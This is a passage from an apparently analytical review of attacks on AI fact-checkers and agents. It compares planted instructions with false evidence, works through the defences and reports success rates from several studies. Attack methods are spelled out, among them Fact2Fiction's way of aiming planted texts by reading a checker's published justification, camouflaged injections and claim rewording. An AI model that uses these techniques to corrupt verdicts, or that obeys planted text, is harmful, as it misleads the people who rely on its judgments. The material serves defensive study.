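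Input filters do somewhat better. PromptArmor has a language model search incoming text for planted instructions and delete them before the agent reads it. PIA-Detection uses a smaller model trained for the same purpose. Both get partial marks because they can stop an explicit command from distorting a judgment, if they catch it. Three defence packages for OpenClaw, an agent framework with community-written add-ons, also get partial marks, largely for similar filtering and rules.

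Qu and colleagues assigned these grades in a position paper, based on how each defence is designed, and did not check them by attacking the eleven systems. CaMeL's score of zero is still fairly secure, because its designers do not claim otherwise. Narisetty and colleagues note that the designers list attacks that affect only text as an explicit non-goal, and Schlichtkrull quotes the designers as excluding attacks with "no consequences on the data flow".

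"Partial" is much less informative, because it could describe a filter that stops nearly every attack or one that stops very few. It also gives filters credit for removing commands, but Qu and colleagues say an attacker can manipulate judgment without any command. The boast about leading experts in their example contains no instruction for a filter to find.

Qu and colleagues give a convincing reason for the gap. Tool calls and their arguments are structured objects, which software can keep apart from untrusted text or track as they move. An agent that reviews a paper or assesses evidence has to read the untrusted text to decide, so a designer can't isolate the decision from it. Qu and colleagues accept that no current filter or detector can guarantee that the equation holds for every irrelevant addition. They defend it as a target, much as engineers defined correctness for programs long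 before they could prove it for large ones.

### False evidence and the meaning of "irrelevant"

A target has to be clearly defined even if nobody can reach it yet. Qu and colleagues anticipate the objection that judgment integrity is too vague to be useful, and reply that it needs explicit treatment all the more because it is hard to formalise. That is a reason to work on the definition, but it doesn't settle what "task-irrelevant" means when the planted text is false evidence.

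The water company's other option was the visible sentence reporting a reassuring laboratory retest that never took place. Whether that sentence is irrelevant depends on whether one stresses the "ground-truth answer" or the "correct reasoner" in the definition.

If the standard is the truth about the water, the sentence is irrelevant. The lead is still there, so the verdict must stay "supported". No checker can always meet this standard by reading only the five pages. The same five pages could describe a second city where the company replaced the pipes, the laboratory really did retest the taps afterward, and the water is now within the limit. A checker that always gives identical text the same verdict will be wrong about one of the cities. To tell them apart, it needs evidence from outside the pages, such as the laboratory's own records.

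If the standard is what a careful reader should conclude from the evidence, the sentence can be relevant. The reader now has the university's measurements above the limit and a more recent report of samples within it. Under AVeriTeC's guidelines, labels depend on the evidence presented, and the label is "conflicting evidence" when sources disagree. The correct label has then changed, the equation no longer applies, and the company has removed the "supported" verdict without any breach of judgment integrity.

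The result also depends on how careful the reader is. Someone who looks for the laboratory's report, finds none and notices that the company has an interest in the answer may well stay with "supported". For that reader the sentence is again irrelevant, and a checker violates the equation by believing it. Before applying the equation to false evidence, a tester must decide how much outside checking a correct reasoner would do.

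The example of the boastful paper has the same problem. Qu and colleagues treat the praise as rhetoric that leaves the paper's technical contribution unchanged. But a statement that leading experts admire a paper is also a factual claim. A reviewer might reasonably give it a little weight if it is true, so a false one gives the reviewer false evidence.

Stricter and looser definitions of integrity both avoid the ambiguity, but each has a drawback. *Pincer* (2026), which deals with agents that request access to resources, defines "grant integrity" to mean that the system grants a request only if it would also grant it with all the untrusted text removed. An attacker then can't gain access through a hidden order or a false statement. For a fact-checker, though, removing the untrusted text would remove all five pages, and the model would have to judge the water using only what it learned in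 training.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and permissions. The imaginary agent's model reads untrusted text as data but never follows instructions in it. The real agent has integrity if an attacker can cause only those effects through it that they could also cause through the imaginary one. The definition is about effects such as payments, but it can be extended to verdicts. The imaginary checker would not follow the company's hidden order, so a verdict that depends on following it is a breach. The imaginary checker would read the invented retest as data and could reach a "refuted" verdict because of it, so that verdict is not a breach. This definition gives designers a clear test for planted instructions, but they have to deal with the company's lie by other means.

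## The case for making models resist planted instructions

OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers train their models to treat what they read as data, so that an order on a web page has no more force than any other sentence there. If this training worked perfectly, it would protect verdicts as well as passwords and payments, because a planted order causes harm only when the model follows it. Unlike limits on tools, which take effect when a model tries to act, this defence takes effect as the model reads, before it reaches a judgment. It could therefore help in the tap-water example, where the checker never attempts a forbidden action.

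*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts prompt injection with jailbreaks, in which the user asks for something harmful and the model only needs to decline. In a prompt injection, a stranger plants the instruction and the user's request is legitimate, so the model has to complete the request using the honest material around the instruction. If a checker notices the water company's hidden instruction and discards the page, it loses a useful map of the pipes. If it gives up and answers "not enough evidence", the company gets part of what it wanted.

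### Ranking the sources of instructions

The software around a language model labels each piece of text with a role, such as developer instructions, user request or tool result. Developers can train a model on examples in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the one with more authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, ranks system and developer instructions above the user's. Instructions in third-party content should not redirect the agent at all.

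This training relies on the role attached to each passage and changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The page stays the same, so the checker would still read the company's hidden order, but the order would carry no authority because it came in a tool result.

However, models don't always recognise roles by their markers. Willison (2026) describes a paper on "role confusion" by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that a model relies more on a text's style than on its role marker. Text that imitates a model's private reasoning can therefore carry the same authority as that reasoning. When the researchers reworded such attacks so that they no longer matched the style of the model's reasoning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would see almost no difference in meaning.

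Fact-checking may raise a further difficulty. Ranking instructions by priority settles conflicts between them, but a planted order to answer "refuted" doesn't openly conflict with a request that leaves the label open.

### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, developers plant instructions in the material a model reads and adjust its weights until it completes the user's task anyway. He, Wang and colleagues describe several versions. StruQ trains the model to respond to a contaminated page as it would to the clean one. This objective is close to the judgment integrity equation, but it covers only the attacks in the training set. SecAlign trains the model to prefer, from a pair of responses, the one that serves the user. Other methods use reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts whole tasks and earns a reward if it completes the user's task without carrying out the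 attacker's.

Training a model to resist planted instructions takes more attacks than people can write by hand, so developers train another model to produce them. OpenAI tested its attacker model, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 in scenarios copied from a public competition, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

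A more successful attacker doesn't necessarily produce a more resistant model. He, Wang and colleagues compared two attacker models, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both learn by writing a group of candidate injections and trying them on the target. A candidate scores r = 1 if the target carries out the planted task and r = 0 otherwise. The training compares each score with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

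A = (r − μ) / σ

Candidates with a positive A become more likely next time. If two of eight succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. A does not depend on how a candidate succeeded, so once the attacker model finds one trick that works, it can keep getting the reward by rewording it. Both methods also reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording rather than strategy.

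During training, PISmith's attacks succeeded against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 68.75% of the time, and RL-Hammer's succeeded 33.39% of the time. Yet the model trained on PISmith's attacks was more vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. The strongest of the three tested succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

PIPETTE, the researchers' method, breaks successful attacks down into reusable strategies and rewards the attacker model for finding an attack that doesn't fit the existing ones. If training gives one score to a whole run, the defending model may learn to stop work whenever a page looks suspicious. PIPETTE therefore assigns credit to individual words and word fragments, so that the model learns which parts of its reasoning came from the planted order and which served the user.

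### Detectors that read the page first

A detector is a separate program that looks for commands in incoming text. It changes what the model receives, or stops the model before it acts, without altering the model's weights. PromptArmor deletes the instructions it finds. In many of its products, Anthropic runs "probes" that inspect tool results and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction, according to its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

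A good detector can make up for a weaker model. In Anthropic's coding tests, probes reduced the share of successful attempts from 7.03% to 2.09% against the older Opus 4.8, and from 0.56% to 0.18% against Opus 5. The benefit depends on the quality of the safeguards. In an earlier test of a browser agent running Opus 4.5, Anthropic's old safeguards only reduced the success rate from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

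Detectors can miss an injection that doesn't look like a command. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) summarises earlier work in which standard detectors missed more than 90% of injections written in the vocabulary of the surrounding document. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, caught none of them.

### What the 2026 figures count

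Developers report large improvements this year. OpenAI runs its internal tests with GPT-Red, the same approach that supplies its training attacks. In these tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. The earlier figure matches the 3.77% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Astra also scored 99.99% on OpenAI's instruction-ranking test, but that test covers users who try to override a developer, which is not how planted text reaches a fact-checker.

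The best comparison between developers comes from Gray Swan, a security company. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. Contestants had to take over an agent without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios. Anthropic reports results on a version that uses 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on many models.

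Anthropic also reports adaptive tests, in which the attacker refines its attempts. These tests used Gray Swan's Shade tool against coding agents and professional attackers against a browser agent. Willison describes a smaller independent test in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to try to extract a secret by emailing his assistant, which ran on Opus 4.6.

| Test and model | What counted as success for the attacker | Result |
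|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's indirect attacks, GPT-6 Astra | redirecting the agent beyond the user's request | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 5 | an irreversible harmful action, such as a leak, deletion or payment | 0.2% in one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | the same | 3.1% in one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Muse Spark (Meta) | the same | 16.5% within 15 attempts |
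| Shade coding test, Claude Opus 5 | the model following the planted instruction | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Browser test, Claude Opus 5 | an effect that a program could verify in the test environment | 3.70% of attempts, none with full safeguards |
| Email challenge, Claude Opus 4.6 | leaking a secret | none in 6,000 attempts |

These tests mostly count leaks and actions, so a checker that returned a false "refuted" could pass nearly all of them. The zero in the browser test is especially hard to apply to verdicts because it comes from "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. A corrupted verdict involves no dangerous call, so only the probes could help.

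Results also vary greatly between tests that measure similar things. In OpenAI's own tests, the GPT-5.6 variant Luna resisted indirect attacks slightly better than Sol, but on Gray Swan's benchmark attackers succeeded against Luna 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts, more than twice their rate against Sol. The rate against Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the same benchmark was only 2.6%, but 29.7% of attempts succeeded against it in the browser test without safeguards. If one test of harmful actions predicts another so poorly, neither is likely to be a good predictor of whether injections can change a model's verdicts.

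*Hidden in Memory* (2026) gives a reason to expect worse results for verdicts. It tested AI assistants with planted false memories and measured changes in their answers separately from changes in their actions. When a later request was close to the attacker's goal, the attack changed answers in 73.9% of cases and actions in 66.0%. When the request was distant from the goal, the rates were 1.0% and 5.0%. An order to return a particular verdict is always close to a fact-checker's task. However, the experiments did not involve fact-checking, so the size of the gap may be different there.

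### Attackers who adapt

A static test plants prepared text once, while an adaptive attacker keeps rewriting the text in response to what the model does. He, Wang and colleagues automate this by having one language model write the injections and another score how close each came to working, sometimes over hundreds of attempts on a single task. PIPETTE's models resisted almost all static attacks. In adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, the agent carried out the planted task between 0% and 10% of the time across the three models tested. This result is strong, but it comes from the method's own designers. Qu and colleagues cite studies in which adaptive attackers got past earlier training methods of the StruQ and SecAlign type.

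A low success rate per attempt protects less when the attacker can try many times. Shade had 200 attempts at each coding scenario. When Opus 5 reasoned before acting, 0.56% of attempts worked, but at least one worked in almost a third of the scenarios. Anthropic considers this test generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the system they are targeting and risk detection if they keep trying.

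That reassurance is weaker for a public fact-checker. Anyone can ask @Grok to check a claim, so the water company could put up a page, ask about the lead, reword the page and ask again. Its questions would look like any resident's. Once a version worked, the company could leave it up for everyone else who asks.

The newest defences have had little outside testing so far. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of the 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. Willison, who reports the result, wants more independent confirmation. He accepts that training has made injection much harder, but still advises against any system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

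### Injections in the style of the subject

Pai's June 2026 experiment comes closer to fact-checking, because an attack succeeded if it changed the agent's conclusion. It used 45 tasks, split equally among finance, law and general questions. In each, an agent drew a conclusion from a synthetic professional document, such as a fund's risk rating. The attacker added either an open command to ignore previous instructions or a "camouflaged" passage, written by a language model that had read the document and copied its vocabulary. Another model judged whether the agent went along with the attacker.

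The defences needed no retraining. Spotlighting surrounds the document with markers that label it as untrusted. Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the document. Paraphrasing has another model, Claude Haiku, rewrite the document in neutral language before the agent reads it. Pai also tested combinations of these defences, as well as Llama Guard 4, a classifier that blocks the whole document if it seems unsafe. The experiment had 3,510 trials.

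| Attack and defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open command, no defence | 0.0% | 21.1% | 38.9% |
| Camouflaged, no defence | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Camouflaged, spotlighting | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Camouflaged, sandwiching | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Camouflaged, spotlighting and sandwiching | 4.4% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| Camouflaged, paraphrasing | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
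| Camouflaged, paraphrasing and spotlighting | 3.3% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Camouflaged, Llama Guard 4 | 11.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |

Claude Haiku never followed an open command, but camouflaged passages changed its conclusion in about one trial in seven. It would have scored perfectly on a test limited to open commands. Finance was the most vulnerable subject, and camouflaged passages succeeded there in 26.7% to 33.3% of trials with no defence.

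Paraphrasing worked best overall. In one trial, a planted passage in the voice of an analyst argued that a fund's "medium-high" risk rating was too cautious, and Gemini rated the fund "low". After paraphrasing, Gemini returned "medium-high" and cited the risks described in the document. Pai argues that rewriting removes the authoritative tone but keeps the facts. If so, paraphrasing would help less against the water company's invented laboratory retest, because a faithful paraphrase would keep the retest.

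The models in this experiment are small or old, and each rate comes from 90 trials, or 45 for Llama Guard. No person checked the judge model's decisions. The attacker did not adapt to the defences, and Pai leaves open whether an attacker could write a camouflaged passage that survives paraphrasing.

### A model that ignores every command

Many of Pai's camouflaged passages only assert a conclusion, so they are closer to false evidence than to planted instructions. Critics such as Qu and colleagues see this as the limit of relying on resistance to instructions, and they note that training methods like StruQ and SecAlign guarantee nothing about a model's judgments. Even a checker that ignored every planted instruction could still believe the water company's invented retest.

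A recent attack on Claude Code shows the same gap outside fact-checking. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, claims an 80% success rate against auto mode with a file archive that causes the agent to run malicious code. The agent does ordinary work in an environment the attacker has set up and, as Willison acknowledges, never follows a planted instruction.

Those who favour training can reply that planted instructions are the easiest attack and worth stopping for that reason. Anthropic notes that a single planted instruction on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. An order to answer "refuted" can work whatever the other pages contain, whereas a lie has to suit the claim and outweigh the university's measurements. This argument doesn't require complete protection. Schneier (2026) holds in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing injection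 is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

How much an operator gains from making a model resist planted instructions depends on the model. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, Pai's open commands worked almost twice as often as passages camouflaged as part of the document, so blocking commands would remove the more effective attack. Claude Haiku already ignored every open command, and all its errors under attack came from the camouflaged passages.

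## The case that false evidence matters more than hidden instructions

Schlichtkrull argues that an attacker doesn't need commands, because lying to the model is enough. He calls this an "attack by content". The argument applies especially well to fact-checking, where a lie can lead the model to answer "refuted" while it weighs evidence as its designers intended. An order to give that answer works only if the model stops weighing evidence and obeys.

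### Attacks by content

Schlichtkrull sorts attacks on language models by how the attacker's text reaches the model and by whether that text gives instructions or information, which he calls data.

| | Direct: the user types it | Indirect: the model finds it in a document |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Classic prompt injection, such as an order to play a character who has no rules | Indirect prompt injection, such as an order to send money, hidden in a recipe |
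| Data | Persuasion, such as a touching family story told to obtain a dangerous recipe | Attack by content, such as a false promise of free flights for life in return for a payment |

An attack by content, such as the false refund offer on the £100 airline ticket, makes cooperating with the attacker look like a shortcut to the agent's own goal. The text can be an outright lie, but it can also leave out details, present only one side of a dispute or use a bad argument.

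Some people already write false material for machines to read. When resellers were asking up to $9,000 for a scarce graphics card, other people posted fake eBay listings meant to trick automated buyers, with warnings to keep humans from buying. Schlichtkrull expects more of this "botbait" as agents become more common, partly because people may have fewer qualms about cheating a machine.

A filter for detecting such lies by their wording would probably fail, because language models can imitate the style of truthful writing. Schlichtkrull cites research in which even human experts did no better than chance when they judged deceit from surface signs.

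### How often agents passed on false documents

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 fictional scenarios, ten each about charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Claude Opus 4 drafted the scenarios, and he edited them to make them plausible. In each one, an agent researching for a user received a false or misleading document from a search and had to decide whether to include it in the user's summary.

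On average, the models accepted 88.6% of the documents. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the fewest, at 61.7%, while three models each accepted 98.3%. The models accepted 99.5% of the fake charities, compared with 75.0% of the healthcare documents and 71.4% of the financial ones. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten healthcare documents but accepted all ten charities. Fake charities may be especially hard to catch because people give most just after a disaster, before reliable evidence about a new charity has reached the web.

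Schlichtkrull then repeated the test, giving the models a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both. The table shows the share of documents that five of the models passed on.

| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65.0% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
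| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With both the source warning and the fact-check, the rate ranged from zero to 31.7% across the 19 models. The warning worked better than the fact-check for every model. Larger models did not generally do better. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four Llama models, was the least likely of them to pass on a false document and made the best use of a fact-check.

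The 88.6% measures how often agents forwarded a misleading document, not how often false evidence changes a verdict. The agents saw a single document with no competing evidence and weren't asked to decide whether a claim was true. The score counts only misleading documents, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect 0%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Schlichtkrull proposes that agents protect themselves by fact-checking what they read, but the fact-check in his test was always correct because he wrote it himself. In practice, the fact-check has to come from a system that reads the same web as the agent. He acknowledges that the best automated systems get only 60–65% of real-world claims right and that an attacker could plant material in their sources.

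If an attack targets an AI fact-checker, a second fact-checker faces the same attack. One suggested defense is to consult databases of published fact-checks. This would help with claims that circulate repeatedly, but probably nobody has already checked a local claim, such as one about lead in an old town's tap water. If models give heavy weight to warnings about sources, an attacker might also plant a false warning about an honest source.

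### An attack that reads the justification

He et al. attacked complete fact-checkers with false evidence and measured the verdicts. Their attacker knows nothing about the system's internal design, model or search software, but can submit the claim beforehand and read the verdict and justification. The attacker can then add a limited number of short texts to the store of pages the fact-checker searches for that claim.

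The attack, Fact2Fiction, uses the fact-checker's justification to determine what the planted text must rebut. In one example from the paper, a fact-checker refutes the claim that a New Zealand food bill bans gardening. It acknowledges in its justification that the bill puts small limits on community gardens, but stresses that people may still grow food for themselves. The attack tailors its planted text to contradict this last point by describing burdensome rules that also cover personal gardens, which is more targeted than a generic lie that the bill restricts gardening.

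One language model plans the attack and another carries it out. The planner splits the claim into as many as ten questions, imitating the way a fact-checker works, and chooses a false answer to each. It keeps the answers consistent with one another, because contradictory lies could expose the deception. It also scores each question from 0 to 10 for its importance in the justification. If the attacker can plant m texts and question k has score wₖ, the number of texts for that question is roughly

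mₖ = m × wₖ / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Suppose the attacker can plant eight texts and three questions score 9, 6 and 1. Their shares are 4.5, 3 and 0.5 texts before rounding, so nearly all the texts go to the two questions that decided the verdict. The planner also guesses which search queries the fact-checker will use. The second model then writes passages of up to 30 words that fit the false answers, and attaches a likely query to each so that the search will find it.

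He and colleagues tested the attack on DEFAME and InFact, which break a claim into parts, and on a system they call Simple, which searches once for the whole claim. They tested each system only on AVeriTeC claims it had already judged correctly, which came to between 265 and 274 per system. A claim's store held 823 passages on average, so a poisoning budget of 1% is about eight planted texts and 8% is about 66. The attacks and the fact-checkers all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024.

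The Fact2Fiction paper compares its attack with four simpler ones. The crudest repeats a false claim as if it were evidence, or states that a true claim is false. Another is a fixed instruction to return the attacker's verdict. In the "generic disinformation" attack, a language model writes false evidence about the claim as a whole. PoisonedRAG, an earlier method, does the same but adds the claim to each passage to make it easier to find. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of verdicts reversed, at budgets of 1% and 8%.

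| Planted text | DEFAME | InFact | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition or denial of the claim | 17.8%, 18.2% | 14.6%, 16.4% | 24.2%, 26.8% |
| Fixed instruction | 19.3%, 21.2% | 16.1%, 13.9% | 34.7%, 40.0% |
| Generic disinformation | 24.5%, 42.4% | 31.8%, 43.4% | 25.7%, 56.6% |
| PoisonedRAG | 33.5%, 42.4% | 35.8%, 45.3% | 42.4%, 57.4% |
| Fact2Fiction | 42.4%, 63.6% | 46.0%, 59.9% | 43.4%, 65.7% |

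With the larger budget, tailored false evidence inverted three times as many of DEFAME's verdicts as the instruction did. The instruction barely did better than repeating or denying the claim.

Splitting a claim into parts gave some protection against PoisonedRAG, which inverted 57.4% of verdicts on Simple but only 42.4% on DEFAME. The protection mostly disappeared once the attacker split the claim too.

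Publishing the justification helped the attacker most when the attacker's budget was small. With a 1% budget on InFact, success fell from 46.0% to 33.6% when the attacker spread the texts evenly over the questions instead of according to each question's importance in the justification. With an 8% budget, the same change lowered success by only three points, because the attacker had enough texts to cover every question. An operator could hide the justification, but users would then have no way to judge the verdict.

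### Why the planted instruction did badly

In two of the three systems He and colleagues measured, searches often returned the planted instruction. It made up 43–46% of the passages DEFAME retrieved and 50–53% of those Simple retrieved, probably because it quotes the claim in full and so closely matches any search about the claim. These results contradict the researchers' reason for expecting planted instructions to fail, which is that fact-checkers search by meaning and will rarely retrieve an instruction because it means something different from evidence.

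The explanation fits InFact better, since only 16–18% of what it retrieved was the instruction. InFact searches for answers to separate questions, and a text about the whole claim matches those questions less well. But retrieval can't fully explain InFact's results either, because at a 1% budget, generic disinformation inverted twice as many verdicts as the instruction while making up only slightly more of the retrieved passages (20.5% against 16.4%).

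The instruction also had less effect on DEFAME once retrieved. At 1%, it took up similar shares of the evidence on Simple and DEFAME, but it inverted 34.7% of verdicts on Simple and 19.3% on DEFAME. Both systems ran on the same model, so the difference presumably lies in how they use it. An order about the final verdict may have little effect while DEFAME is planning searches and analysing partial results, and may have lost its influence by the time the model chooses a label. False evidence would survive these steps better, because a false answer to an intermediate question becomes part of the reasoning. He and colleagues did not test this explanation.

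The comparison was also unequal. The instruction was one fixed sentence that nobody had tried to improve, while Fact2Fiction wrote new text for each claim after reading the system's reasons. An attacker who put the same effort into instructions might do much better. Generic disinformation is a fairer comparison, and the instruction outperformed it against Simple at a 1% budget, 34.7% to 25.7%. On DEFAME at the same budget, the instruction caused slightly more wrong verdicts overall (39.4% against 36.1%) but fewer complete reversals.

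Some of the lower rates may reflect chance. The test included only claims that each system had got right the first time, and a few verdicts might have changed on a second run even with nothing planted. This matters little for a rate of 63.6%, but it makes the small gap between the rates for the instruction and the repeated claim hard to interpret.

### A few planted passages among honest ones

An attacker who can plant many passages can outnumber the honest evidence, though this is harder when reliable sources have covered a claim well. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allowed the attacker only one to five passages per claim. The attacking model tests each passage on a stand-in fact-checker, so the attacker needs no access to the real system. The stand-in receives the passage along with honest passages that contradict it. If it still returns the correct verdict, the attacking model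 revises the passage and tries again.

They tested the attack on 11 language models with 100 claims from each of four datasets, covering general knowledge, science, health and climate. On average it inverted 86% of verdicts, although fewer than one passage in a million was planted. That share is a poor guide to how much planted text a model reads, because the stores hold up to millions of passages on every subject. When the attacker planted five passages and the fact-checker read only five, all five could be planted, and the attack succeeded 84–90% of the time, depending on the type of model. When the fact-checker read ten passages, about half of them honest, the success rate fell to 65–80%, which is still high for a system that has correct evidence in front of it.

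Wu and colleagues also tested planted instructions, which allows a second comparison with false evidence. For the results in the table, the fact-checker read ten passages. Each cell gives the share of verdicts inverted with one planted passage and then with five.

| Dataset | Llama 3.3 70B, instruction | Llama 3.3 70B, ADMIT | GPT-4o, instruction | GPT-4o, ADMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (general) | 39%, 14% | 58%, 73% | 6%, 6% | 44%, 63% |
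| HealthVer | 31%, 32% | 43%, 76% | 15%, 5% | 21%, 59% |
| SciFact (science) | 40%, 19% | 54%, 85% | 18%, 9% | 48%, 82% |
| Climate-FEVER | 50%, 36% | 57%, 76% | 16%, 11% | 40%, 67% |

GPT-4o mostly resisted the hidden instruction but not the false evidence. Llama was vulnerable to both, and with one planted passage the gap between the two attacks on climate claims was only seven points. More false evidence helped the attacker in every row of the results, while repeating the instruction usually made it less effective. Perhaps repetition makes the instruction look more suspicious, but Wu and colleagues don't establish the cause.

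Against Llama, a single instruction beat a single passage of ordinary machine-written disinformation on three of the four datasets. ADMIT's advantage over instructions therefore depends partly on revising each passage until it works. The attacker's effort also explains part of the difference in Fact2Fiction.

CorruptRAG, another attack in the same experiment, complicates the comparison. It plants a note saying that many outdated sources get the claim wrong and that the latest data show the opposite. Wu and colleagues class it as a malicious instruction, but this report counts it as false evidence because it gives no order and makes a false statement about the other evidence. With one planted passage against GPT-4o, it inverted 24% of verdicts on health claims, 50% on science and 49% on climate, slightly more than ADMIT each time. A simple lie about which sources are out of date can apparently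 invert as many verdicts as a carefully revised lie about the subject itself.

Tailoring false evidence to each claim costs little. Wu and colleagues spent an average of $0.013 on each passage that fooled the stand-in, and 41% of their first drafts succeeded.

The tests left out one of the best defences, checking the source, because the fact-checkers saw only text, with no reliable record of who published it or when. One of the planted passages imitates a news agency report, and a system that looked for the report on the agency's own website would not find it. Checking the publisher would stop attackers from posing as someone else, though not from writing under their own name, as the water company does.

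### Whether better models resist false evidence

Most of these experiments used models from 2024, and developers have since made models much better at ignoring planted commands. If that progress has not extended to false evidence, false evidence is now the larger problem. The experimental results on this are mixed.

He and colleagues repeated the attack on DEFAME with different models inside the fact-checker. At a 1% budget, Fact2Fiction inverted 42.4% of verdicts with GPT-4o-mini but only 24.4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 25.5% with DeepSeek-V3. At 8%, Gemini and DeepSeek were still wrong in the attacker's favour about 46% of the time. A better model can also help the attacker. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the false evidence used against the GPT-4o-mini version, success at 8% rose from 63.6% to 70.6%.

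Models that reason at length before answering were not clearly safer. When about half the evidence was honest, Wu and colleagues inverted 67% of these models' verdicts, compared with 65% for commercial models and 80% for openly available ones. Attacks also succeeded against agents that run their own searches in several rounds, 37–65% of the time with few planted passages and 88–94% with more. Wu and colleagues think this happened because the agents tended to push for a confident answer, when conflicting evidence would often have justified withholding judgment.

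In some cases the verdict changed but the justification still reflected some of the honest evidence. Advanced reasoning models sometimes returned the attacker's label with a justification that included doubts about the quality of the sources. A careful reader might notice the mismatch, but software that uses only the label would not detect it.

### Fact-checkers that cannot follow instructions

Researchers attacked fact-checkers with false evidence before these systems relied on chatbots. Liu and colleagues count 13 attacks on evidence in their survey. In one from 2022, Du, Bosselut and Manning used Grover, a program that generates fake news, to add fabricated articles to the evidence. Accuracy fell further as they added more. Claims that had too little evidence for a verdict were especially vulnerable, presumably because nothing contradicted the fabricated articles.

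*Fact-Saboteurs*, by Abdelnabi and Fritz (2023), classified ways to manipulate evidence and tested several. According to Liu and colleagues, one attack rewrote evidence to support a false claim while keeping it consistent with the surrounding text. It could reverse "refuted" verdicts but was hard to use when a claim had no clear evidence to rewrite. Another attack used GPT-2, an early language model, trained to write new supporting evidence, and it worked in both cases. An attacker can also delete evidence. When researchers removed phrases from the evidence, fact-checking models often failed to detect that what remained was insufficient to judge the claim. Missing adverbs were the hardest to detect.

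Many of the models in these studies were small classifiers such as BERT, which assign labels and can't follow instructions written in ordinary language. False evidence still changed their verdicts. This is the clearest support for treating false evidence and hidden instructions as separate problems.

### Changing the claim instead of the evidence

An attacker who controls neither the evidence nor the fact-checker may still control how a claim is worded, which is a third way to get a wrong verdict.

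In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider rewording the claim the more realistic attack on systems that search the open web, because it requires only access to the input. Their program is designed to reword a claim without changing its factual meaning, and it tries new versions on a stand-in fact-checker until the verdict is wrong. Some versions use rare synonyms or unusual names so that the search finds poor evidence. Others add true but irrelevant statements or double negatives, or replace a name with an indirect description that the system must resolve first. The attack reduced accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7%. The final count included rewrites that did not contradict the original claim, even if they no longer matched it exactly, and people checked the doubtful cases. Some of the drop may therefore come from slight changes in meaning.

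In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a small open model rewrite each claim in 15 ways, using propaganda techniques such as slogans, appeals to popularity and deliberate vagueness. On FEVER, a classifier that received the correct evidence was right 94.3% of the time on the original claims and 76.4% on the rewritten ones. When the attacker could choose the most damaging version of each claim, accuracy fell to 16.4%.

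The correct evidence gave good protection against an attacker who picked a technique at random. Only 7.0% of the false FEVER claims that the classifier had previously caught passed as true. True claims fared worse, with 39.2% now labelled false. Vagueness was the most effective way to get a false claim accepted, partly because it removes details that evidence could contradict. It also gives the search less to match, as when "50 days" becomes "approximately one and a half months".

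These are small classifiers trained on Wikipedia claims, and the worst-case attacker has to query the classifier on every version. Leite and colleagues also kept any technique that preserved the correct label in more than 80% of a checked sample. When the label wasn't preserved, it rarely switched between true and false, so some claims probably became too vague to judge. A fact-checker that could answer "not enough evidence" might have handled those correctly.

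### Filters for false evidence

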